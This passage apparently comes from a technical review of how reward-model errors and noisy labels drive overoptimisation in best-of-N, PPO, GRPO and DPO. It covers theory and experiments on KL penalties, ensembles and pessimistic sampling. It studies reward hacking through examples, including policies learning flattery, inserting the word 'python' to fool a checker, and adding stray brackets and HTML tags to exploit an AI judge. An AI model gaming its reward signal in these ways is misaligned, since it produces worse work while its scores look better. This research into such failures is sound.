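A simple case shows how the √N term can arise. Suppose the reward model overrates one response in 100 by 0.2 and scores the rest correctly, so its root-mean-square error, E, is 0.02. If the overrated responses have the highest scores, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, with an error of 0.2, or ten times E. In general, overrating one response in N by E√N gives a root-mean-square error of E. As N increases, the overrated responses become rarer, but the error on each one grows.

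Huang and colleagues also prove that no selection method can guarantee a regret below about E√C/4. Best-of-N doesn't always get close to this limit. For any N, there is a problem where its regret is at least about E^(2/3), even with good coverage. When E is 0.01, this bound is about 0.046, more than four times E. If N is small, the samples may not contain enough information for any method to match the target. If N is large, best-of-N may pick rare, overrated responses.

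However, tuned best-of-N comes close to the limit if the target policy never multiplies any response's probability by more than a moderate factor, because the first term of the bound then falls exponentially with N. This applies to tasks with only right and wrong answers, where the ideal policy gives wrong answers zero probability and multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor.

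### Pessimistic sampling

For the other cases, Huang and colleagues propose a sampling rule with separate settings for the number of responses, N, and for caution, γ. The rule draws N responses and gives each a weight of (score − t)/γ, or zero if the score is below t, a cutoff chosen so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

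In the beach example with γ = 0.5, the cutoff is 0. The rule never returns the vague summary, and returns the fair one 60% of the time and the good one 40%. No weight can be much larger than the range of scores divided by γ, whatever the value of N, so increasing N makes the sampling more precise without allowing more drift.

The rule approximates the best policy under a penalty on chi-squared rather than KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence depends on the probability ratios rather than their logarithms, so large ratios increase it much more. Mroueh's bound on it for best-of-N is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is about 6,250 at N = 12,500, where K is only 8.43 nats.

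With the ideal γ, regret is proportional to E√C, which matches the lower limit for any method. But the ideal γ depends on E and C, which nobody knows in practice, so engineers have to tune γ.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the reference model and N = 8,192. This table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampling |
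|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Each figure has a margin of about 1 point, so the advantage is clear only for the weakest reward model. Even there, pessimistic sampling mostly prevented harm, since its gain of 0.9 points is hard to distinguish from zero. The comparison also favours pessimistic sampling, because the researchers chose its best γ but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With the OASST model, best-of-N accuracy rose at first and fell only at larger N. Because GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, the theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N would do nearly as well as pessimistic sampling.

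### The case for ordinary best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Adam Block is an author of both papers. They judge a policy by its win rate instead of its average reward. They also replace E with the pairwise error D, the share of random pairs of reference responses that the reward model ranks differently from the true reward.

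The core of their argument is short. Best-of-N never makes a response more than N times as likely as the reference model does. If we compare its answer with a random reference response, the chance that the reward model has the two in the wrong order is therefore at most N × D. When no responses tie, this gives

true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N × D

The earlier reward model that overrates one flattering response in 1,000 has a D of about 0.2%, so best-of-16 must still have a true win rate of at least 94.1% − 3.2% = 90.9%. At N = 1,000, where the gain had already vanished, the inequality gives no useful lower bound.

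The full theorem compares best-of-N with a better target policy, so it adds a term for target responses that the reference model produces too rarely to find in N draws. If chi-squared divergence measures that rarity, the best N is proportional to 1/√D, so doubling D divides the best N by about 1.4. Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method can improve on tuned best-of-N's guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. They also construct problems on which pessimistic sampling has far larger win-rate regret than a simpler rule described below.

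Although this guarantee is optimal, it is weak. N/(N + 1) − N × D exceeds 50% for some N only if D is below about 8%. Many reward models disagree with 25% or more of test labels, although some of those labels are wrong. If 20% of the test labels are random errors, a reward model that matches 75% of them has a true D of about 8%, which is at the threshold. Best-of-N often helps even with worse reward models, because their errors rarely fall exactly where they do the most damage.

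Large N is still harmful under this analysis, because N × D keeps growing. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from a fixed top share of the samples instead of the highest-scoring one. If that share is 5%, the flawed responses in the flattery example make up 0.1% of all responses and so 2% of the top 5%. The rule returns one about 2% of the time, whether N is 1,000 or a million. Its average gain is about 2.0σ, while best-of-1,000 gains nothing and best-of-10,000 loses 2σ.

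However, the rule gives up some of the gain from a good reward model, and someone still has to choose the share. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless people need to raise N safely. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### Which measure of error suits noisy labels?

Random flips can make E large without affecting best-of-N. In the beach example, flipping 25% of the labels shrank the fitted scores but kept their order. Even after shifting the scores by the best constant, E is 0.38, more than half the standard deviation of the true rewards, while D is zero, so a rule based on E would reduce N unnecessarily.

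D, by contrast, can exaggerate how much the reward model's errors matter. With limited data and Bradley–Terry noise, the pairs it misorders are mostly responses that are almost equally good. Each such pair counts fully towards D, although choosing the worse response barely lowers quality. Sriraman and Block prove that D can be zero when E is huge, and large when E is tiny.

D fits preference labels better than average reward does, because labellers report an order rather than a score, and best-of-N uses only the order. However, win rate counts every loss equally, so an answer slightly duller than the reference counts the same as one that recommends a dangerous drug dose. Where rare but serious failures matter, a small D provides little reassurance, and average reward is the better measure of success. Neither measure helps with a bias that labellers share.

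### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N adds a parameter, β, to limit drift from the original model. It draws N responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As β approaches 0 it becomes ordinary best-of-N, and with a very large β it returns a random sample. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between soft best-of-N and the optimal KL-regularised policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, so an engineer can raise N to approximate that policy more closely.

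Unlike ordinary best-of-N, soft selection depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose four draws contain two vague summaries, one fair and one good, and β is 1. Soft selection picks the good summary 61% of the time with the original scores, but only 40% of the time with scores fitted to 25% flipped labels. Random flips therefore make soft selection favour high-scoring responses less strongly, and they have the same effect on the optimal KL-regularised policy.

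Khalaf and colleagues measured how much softer selection can help. They drew 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top 5% of scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When N was about 50 or more, soft selection with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In their experiments with 25% of labels flipped, soft selection could keep gold reward at its peak as N increased. In runs where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was to ignore it and return a random response.

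They found these settings using the true reward. Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, needs responses with both proxy and true scores. For soft selection, it looks for the β at which the two scores are uncorrelated among the returned responses. A positive correlation means that stronger selection would still help, and a negative one means that selection is already too strong.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of samples and returns the highest-scoring sample. If scores are first converted to ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same expected proxy reward. It can therefore approximate the optimal policy with little compute and without a β, but it overoptimises a flawed proxy just as best-of-N does.

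### Penalising unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) lowers the scores of responses that are unusual for the reward model, whereas the softer methods treat all high scores alike. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar text, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward and then applies best-of-N as usual.

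They used the OASST reward model and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy at N = 512:

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

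On GSM8K, the combined method was 3.3 percentage points better at its peak and 9.6 points better at N = 512. The 15.5% improvement that the paper reports is a relative figure comparing the combined method's peak with the old method's result at N = 512. On the two harder test sets, ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests that its scores did more harm than good there.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, orderly and wrong answer about loads of laundry. The penalty moved this response down to 996th place, probably because it lacked the required final line with the answer. A penalty that favours the usual format can raise accuracy on an automatically marked test without detecting mistakes in the reasoning.

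The penalty's effect also depended on the predictor's target. When the target was the features of a randomly initialised network, the penalty never raised peak accuracy, though it still reduced the decline at large N. Predictors that matched the reward model's features more closely did worse, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

None of these experiments added label noise. The penalty should help with noise that affects rare responses. It probably won't help if labellers often misjudge a common kind of response, because the penalty is small for familiar responses even when their scores are wrong.

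### Choosing N in practice

The most direct way to choose N is to measure how the judged quality of the selected response changes with N. This requires a large pool of responses to each prompt in a sample, with every response scored by both the reward model and a trusted judge. For any N up to the pool size, one can then average the judge's scores, weighting each response by its probability of having the highest reward-model score in a random subset of N. Aouad and colleagues used an estimator of this type on their pools of 8,192 responses, so one set of scores covered every N they tested.

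If the judge compares selected responses with reference ones, its random errors flatten the win-rate curve but leave the peak at the same N. A bias that the judge shares with the reward model is more serious, because it makes overoptimisation look like improvement and leads to choosing an N that is too high.

Without a trusted judge, theory offers only rough guidance on how N should change with the amount of data. For large N, K is about log N − 1, so Aouad and colleagues' suggested budget of log(pM) corresponds to N of about 2.7 × p × M. With 300,000 labels and p = 0.01, that is about 8,200. The other two analyses imply much slower growth if E and D both shrink in proportion to 1/√M, as statistical errors often do:

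| Analysis | Best N is proportional to | If noise makes labels worth a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| Aouad and colleagues | M | Divide N by 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | M^(1/3) | Divide N by 1.6 |
| Sriraman and Block | M^(1/4) | Divide N by 1.4 |

The rules differ because they rest on different assumptions about where the errors fall. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a higher proxy reward always means a higher true reward on average. The other two analyses allow the errors to fall on the very responses that best-of-N is most likely to pick. A real reward model is probably somewhere in between, and a few thousand trusted judgements would be more useful for choosing N than any of the three formulas.

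## How does PPO behave with a noisy reward model, and does the KL penalty help?

With a noisy reward model, PPO usually improves the policy at first, then makes it worse if training continues. A KL penalty can prevent the decline, but it also limits real improvements. On balance, the penalty helps when the policy can learn to write responses that the reward model overrates, and does harm when the reward model's errors are purely random.

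Unlike best-of-N, PPO also has no built-in limit on how much more likely any response can become, so it needs a KL penalty or early stopping to impose one.

### One update with the penalty

PPO usually applies the KL penalty at every token, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. Suppose the policy writes a four-token summary of the beach post, the reward model gives it a score of 2, and β is 0.1:

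| Token | Policy probability | Reference probability | Log ratio | Reward for the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.11 |
| date | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| by | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| bike | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 2 − 0.04 = 1.96 |

The total is 1.87. The word "by" gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The value model's predictions spread the final score over the earlier tokens, so "First" can still have a positive advantage despite its penalty.

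The clip then limits the update. With a 20% limit, raising the probability of "First" above 0.36 in this round doesn't improve PPO's objective. But the limit moves with the policy, so a token's probability could rise from 0.001 to almost 1 after about 38 rounds of 20% increases. Even so, Gao and colleagues note that limiting each step makes K grow much more slowly. It also seemed to reduce overoptimisation more than an explicit KL penalty did, and they don't know why.

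Engineers can fix β or, as Ziegler and colleagues did, adjust it during training to hold K near a target. In the beach example with β fixed at 1, flipping 25% of the labels shrinks the score gaps, and the optimal policy's K falls from 0.30 to 0.05 nats. An adaptive β with a target of 0.30 would fall to about 0.43 and restore the original policy. This helps if the noise only shrinks the gaps. If the reward model also ranks responses wrongly, an adaptive β still moves the policy to the target K, but toward the wrong responses.

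### Estimating KL divergence from samples

PPO has to estimate K from the responses it samples. Write δ for the log ratio of policy to reference probability. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares three estimates:

- k1 = δ
- k2 = δ²/2
- k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ

For the beach example's optimal policy at β = 1, they give:

| Summary | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | −0.77 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
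| Fair | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Good | 1.23 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Average over the policy's responses | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

k1 and k3 both average to the true KL divergence, and k3 is never negative. k2 is accurate only when the policy and the reference model are close. Coste and colleagues plot their PPO results against k2, on an axis that runs up to 150. A response with a log ratio of 17 has a k2 of about 145, so these values aren't comparable with the KL values in nats on best-of-N plots.

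An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward, whereas group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most open reasoning models now use, adds it to the loss and differentiates it, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. Instead of using a value model to predict the reward, GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the prediction.

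Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the average push for four combinations and trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with each:

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average push on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
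| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

The result in the second row arises because differentiating k1 gives the gradient of the response's log probability. This gradient averages zero over the policy's own responses because probabilities add up to 1, so the penalty adds random variation without restraining the policy. Using k3 in the loss does restrain the policy, but it follows the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), k2 in the loss has the correct gradient even though its value is wrong.

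Putting k1 in the reward worked better than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable combination. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, the relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. Raising β made both combinations worse. The reward in these experiments was an exact check of the answer, so the penalty had few errors to protect against.

### Responses the reward model never saw

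PPO learns only from responses it samples, so it can exploit a flaw in the reward model only after sampling a response that triggers it. The reference model writes the flattering response from the earlier example once in 1,000 samples, so a batch of 256 has a 23% chance of including at least one. When one appears, the update makes it and similar text more likely. Once flattery makes up 5% of responses, it appears about 13 times per batch. Some of those samples will flatter more than anything in the reward model's training data, and if they score even higher, the next updates will favour them.

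Label noise makes such flaws more common. Coste and colleagues trained reward models on two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, or 92,000 responses in total. A kind of response that the reference model writes once in 50,000 times would appear about twice in that data. If it should lose both comparisons but 25% of the labels are flipped, it has a 1 in 16 chance of winning both. Among 1,000 such kinds of response, about 60 would win both. A single sample from the reference model would rarely be one of these, but PPO searches for high scores and can make any of them common.

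How well does the penalty protect against this? Suppose a response has probability p under the reference model, and the reward model scores it g points above all the others, which are tied. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(g/β), so it makes up half of all responses when

β = g / log((1 − p)/p)

For p = 0.001 and g = 2, this is about 0.29. The optimal policy writes the response 0.7% of the time at β = 1, 5% at β = 0.5 and 96% at β = 0.2. Best-of-16 would write it at most 1.6% of the time. The KL penalty's protection therefore has a fairly sharp threshold, which engineers can't calculate without knowing how much the reward model overrates the responses it misjudges most.

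The KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it applies in the same way to a rare response that deserves its high score and to one that exploits an error in the reward model.

The reward model's accuracy depends on more than the policy's distance from the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tracked a reward model's loss on the current policy's summaries, using a larger reward model for the correct labels. After an initial phase in which the proxy reward rose quickly, the loss fell again as training continued. The direction in which the policy moves can therefore affect the reward model's accuracy as much as the distance does.

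### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

The KL penalty did not help in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β. The gold reward depended only on how far the run had moved from the initial policy in KL divergence. A larger β made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. At equal KL divergence, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the extra proxy reward did not reflect a real improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

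The penalty did more in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with GRPO and a reward model, and stopped every run early according to its win rate during training. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. These are the win rates against reference responses:

| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
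| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

PPO's clip may be one reason for the difference. It already limited how far the policy moved in Gao and colleagues' runs. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so a clip had nothing to limit, and only the learning rate held back the unpenalised runs. The comparison also somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers tried several values of β and kept the best.

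The penalty seems less useful once overoptimisation has begun. *ARMOR* (2026) took the best checkpoint from a mathematics run, made it the new reference model and resumed training with different values of β. None of the usual ways of applying the penalty kept training stable while still improving the model, and at β = 1 the penalty suppressed all changes alike.

Regularly updating the reference model can work better than keeping it fixed. On Reddit summaries, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy at fixed intervals. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy was 78%, compared with 62% with a fixed reference, and two of three other policies also improved by 8 to 16 points. In theory, i such stages have the same optimal policy as a single stage with a KL coefficient of β/i, but lowering β alone did not match the result, so the benefit must come from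 the path that training takes.

### Ensembles of reward models under label noise

Coste and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models reduces the effect of their individual errors. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the gold labels. Each ensemble combined five proxy reward models, which in the main experiments had 44 million parameters each. The five were trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

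They combined the five scores in three ways:

- The *mean* is the average score.
- The *worst-case* score is the lowest of the five.
- The *variance-penalised* score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and response B scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 4.5. B has the higher mean, 1.3 to 1.0, only because one model scored it 4.5. A has the higher worst-case score, 0.9 to 0.4, and the higher variance-penalised score, 1.00 to 0.02 with λ = 0.5.

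With a single reward model and 25% label noise, PPO needed a KL penalty of β = 0.2 to stop overoptimising, and this greatly lowered the gold reward. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and variance-penalised ensemble scores reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. When Coste and colleagues extended these runs from 3,000 to 10,000 PPO steps, the gold reward stayed close to its best level. The plain ensemble mean did best with a penalty ten times as large, β = 0.1.

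The disagreement between the reward models suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance between their scores for each of the policy's responses was much higher from the start. It rose about 2.5-fold during training when PPO optimised the mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, PPO was therefore moving towards responses that some of the models overrated.

An ensemble of small reward models can't correct an error that none of its members can detect. For example, when given a prompt about the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained by PPO with a single reward model named the right airport but then repeatedly called it a major hub, apparently because the reward model gave long answers higher scores. The variance-penalised policy stopped repeating itself but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

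The same reward models also helped best-of-N. At N = 12,500, the ensembles raised the gold reward over that of a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Selecting responses by the conservative scores didn't lead to overoptimisation in either case. Selecting by the mean did with noisy labels, presumably because one model's large overestimate can still decide the winner among thousands of responses. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe in best-of-N with clean labels, which is further evidence that label noise makes it start sooner.

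The mean's failure was mild, however. With 25% noise, best-of-N using the mean beat best-of-N using a single model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the worst-case score and 58.2% for the variance-penalised score. Conservative scoring made more difference in PPO. With the smallest proxies, of 7 million parameters, PPO's win rate over a single model was 51% with the mean and 59% with the variance penalty. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, it was 56% and 63%. These gaps are about twice the standard deviation, so their size is uncertain.

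Coste and colleagues also flipped 35% of the labels and report that the ensembles still improved performance and reduced overoptimisation with both methods. Four reward models worked about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

The results may overstate how much ensembles help elsewhere. The reward models were trained for five passes over the data, which gives them more chance to memorise wrong labels than the single pass Cohere uses. If the five models memorise different things, some of their errors will cancel or show up as disagreement. But they share their pretrained weights and the same wrong labels, so they will have many errors in common. If labellers favour long answers, for example, every model will learn to favour them too, and neither conservative score will lower the reward for length.

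The worst-case score also requires the models to share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. If one model scored everything 3 points lower than the others, it would always have the lowest score, and the ensemble would be no different from using that model alone.

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one. Averaging their weights into a single network takes less compute and can smooth out differences between the models, as the mean of their scores does. But the single network doesn't show where the original models disagree, so it can't be used to calculate either conservative score.

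### Can any β protect against heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues prove that it can't. Write P(t) for the chance that a reference response scores above t, and consider a policy that writes such responses with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. For large t, these responses add at least about 1 to its average proxy reward, and the KL divergence is at most

(1/t) × log((1/t) / P(t))

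With the earlier tail of 1/t³, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the extra reward incurs almost no KL penalty. With a light tail of e^(−t), the divergence approaches 1 nat instead, so the extra reward always incurs a penalty.

The formula for the optimal policy leads to the same conclusion. Its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed. The objective therefore has no maximum, and raising β doesn't help.

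Capping K may not help either. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how severe each exploit is. Making the exploits more severe uses some of the KL budget, so the policy must either exploit less often or let quality fall. When the average reward is already large, the policy loses much less reward by letting quality fall. They think true quality would probably end near the reference model's.

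The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that PPO will find them. PPO can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, and it might never sample one this rare. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together. A real reward model's scores can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because the number of possible texts is finite, so the result matters only if the highest scores are extreme in practice.

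The evidence so far suggests that reward model errors aren't heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring text, as described earlier, and also scored 16,000 ordinary responses. The scores of these responses looked roughly normal, although a sample of that size provides little information about errors rarer than one in 16,000. Random label flips are an unlikely source of heavy tails because they shrink large score gaps the most. Extreme scores are more likely where the network extrapolates beyond its training data.

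A simple remedy is to cap each response's reward so that no exploit can score much higher than a good answer. Capping only the average reward doesn't work, since a policy could still reach the cap with a few extreme exploits. A cap would be harmful where the true value is heavy-tailed, as with a trading agent's profits.

Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model are therefore a poor explanation for the overoptimisation researchers have measured. When the errors have lighter tails, a large enough KL penalty weight β limits the damage.

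### Random errors and exploitable ones

Most experiments on noisy rewards since 2025 have replaced the reward model with a program or an AI judge that marks answers right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 such studies and conclude that the checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger those errors.

If errors are random, training's average signal shrinks by the factor

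J = 1 − (rate of accepting wrong answers) − (rate of rejecting right ones)

When both rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random label flips shrink small gaps between a reward model's scores. GRPO usually also divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which changes the factor somewhat. As long as J is positive, training without a KL penalty should still reach the same policy, but more slowly.

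With a KL penalty, more training can't recover the accuracy lost to noise, because noise weakens the reward relative to the penalty. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and β is 0.2. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), where J is 1 minus twice the fraction of verdicts flipped. It solves the problem 94% of the time with an accurate checker, 58% with 25% of verdicts flipped and 23% with 40% flipped. Lowering β in proportion to J would close the gap.

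The measurements broadly agree, although they vary a lot between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes and no clip, and random flips lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Restoring the clip recovered about 6 points in a short test. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise proves that, in its model of training, corrupted rewards produce a strictly worse final policy.

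The direction of the errors also matters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped test results. Gupta and Joshi report that, with J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6% when most accepted wrong ones. With accurate tests, it solved 20.8%.

Errors that the policy can exploit do far more damage. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy on simple arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

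Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest test of the penalty in both situations. They trained two models on GSM8K, once with a rule that checked the final answer and once with a small AI judge that saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. These are the models' true accuracies:

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
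| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty made no difference or lowered accuracy when the reward came from the rule, but it prevented a collapse in the larger model when the reward came from the AI judge. Without the penalty, the policy had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

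In the last column, a penalty on the size of the training gradient replaces the KL penalty. The idea is that if slightly different responses get very different scores, the reward model is probably wrong about some of them, so training should avoid such responses. The gradient penalty worked best in all four cases. But it shouldn't help with a smooth error, such as a steady bonus for length, and the supporting theory assumes continuous actions rather than text.

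Some errors are neither random nor easy to exploit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the view that this kind of training tolerates noise, arguing that one earlier dataset of supposedly wrong answers contained many correct ones. When the labels really were wrong, more elaborate forms of clipping did no better than plain GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report that answer keys made from the model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

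That last figure is surprisingly small, so part of the improvement in such experiments may have little to do with the reward. Rewards assigned at random raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, possibly because the model had already seen the test problems. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of noise may not carry over to other models.

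### Do laboratories still use a KL penalty?

Practice now varies with the kind of reward. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and says that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This fits the GSM8K results, since a rule that checks a final number leaves the policy little to exploit.

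DeepSeek also corrected its k3 estimate. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy now gives it 0.001, the original estimate gives the token a weight of 100 whenever the policy samples it. These rare, large updates can destabilise training. The correction multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it.

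The KL penalty can stabilize training, which is a reason to keep it even when the rewards are accurate. In large runs, one program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when a trillion-parameter model was trained without the penalty, this mismatch grew without limit, the policy's responses lost variety, and the reward eventually crashed. Shah and colleagues found that even β = 0.005 could steady training when the responses came from an out-of-date copy of the policy.

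A penalty that small may only delay exploitation of a bad reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence, which a model can raise without writing better code. A KL penalty slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical β for training with checkable answers. If a checker wrongly gives full marks to one response and zero to the rest, the threshold formula implies that this response takes over at this β if its probability under the reference model is above about one in 70 billion.

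## What happens when DPO is trained on noisy labels?

DPO usually still improves a language model when a quarter of the labels are wrong, but the gains shrink quickly as that share approaches one half. Training too long on ordinary human labels can also make the model worse. Much of this is because the DPO loss gives wrong labels more influence as the policy learns the correct ranking, and because its KL weight β does not directly limit drift from the reference model.

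### The gradient of a wrong label

Call the implicit reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser the margin, m. The DPO loss on a pair is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's two log probabilities can change m. Gradient descent therefore moves the policy in the direction

β × σ(−m) × (gradient of log π(w) − gradient of log π(l))

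The part in brackets raises the probability of the recorded winner w relative to that of the recorded loser l. As in the reward model's loss, the weight σ(−m) is the predicted probability of the opposite label.

Suppose the policy has learned to put the truly better response 3 points ahead. A correct label on that pair has a margin of 3 and a weight of 0.05. A reversed label has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95, so it pushes 20 times as hard. The last column shows how much of the total push comes from wrong labels when the flip rate ε is 10%:

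| Lead of the better response | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a reversed label | Push from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |

At the start of training, wrong labels contribute to the update only in proportion to their number. Their share of the update passes one half at a lead of 2.2, and beyond that the average update reduces the lead. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) derive the general rule that each pair's average push is proportional to the true preference probability minus the probability that the policy implies. With flipped labels, the frequency in the dataset replaces the true probability, so DPO trains the policy toward the same shrunken gaps as a reward model.

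Like a reward model, the policy can memorise a wrong label. The weight on that pair then falls towards zero, because the policy now ranks the two responses in the same wrong order as the label.

A large weight doesn't prove that a random flip reversed the label, since Bradley–Terry labellers sometimes pick the worse response even without a flip. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculate how well anyone could detect a flip from one label. Even if the true reward gap is known, and the label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or unflipped, the best test is wrong 27% of the time for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every flip among n pairs requires gaps on the order of log n, which is 11.5 for 100,000 pairs, and few real pairs have gaps that large.

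### Why β is not a KL budget

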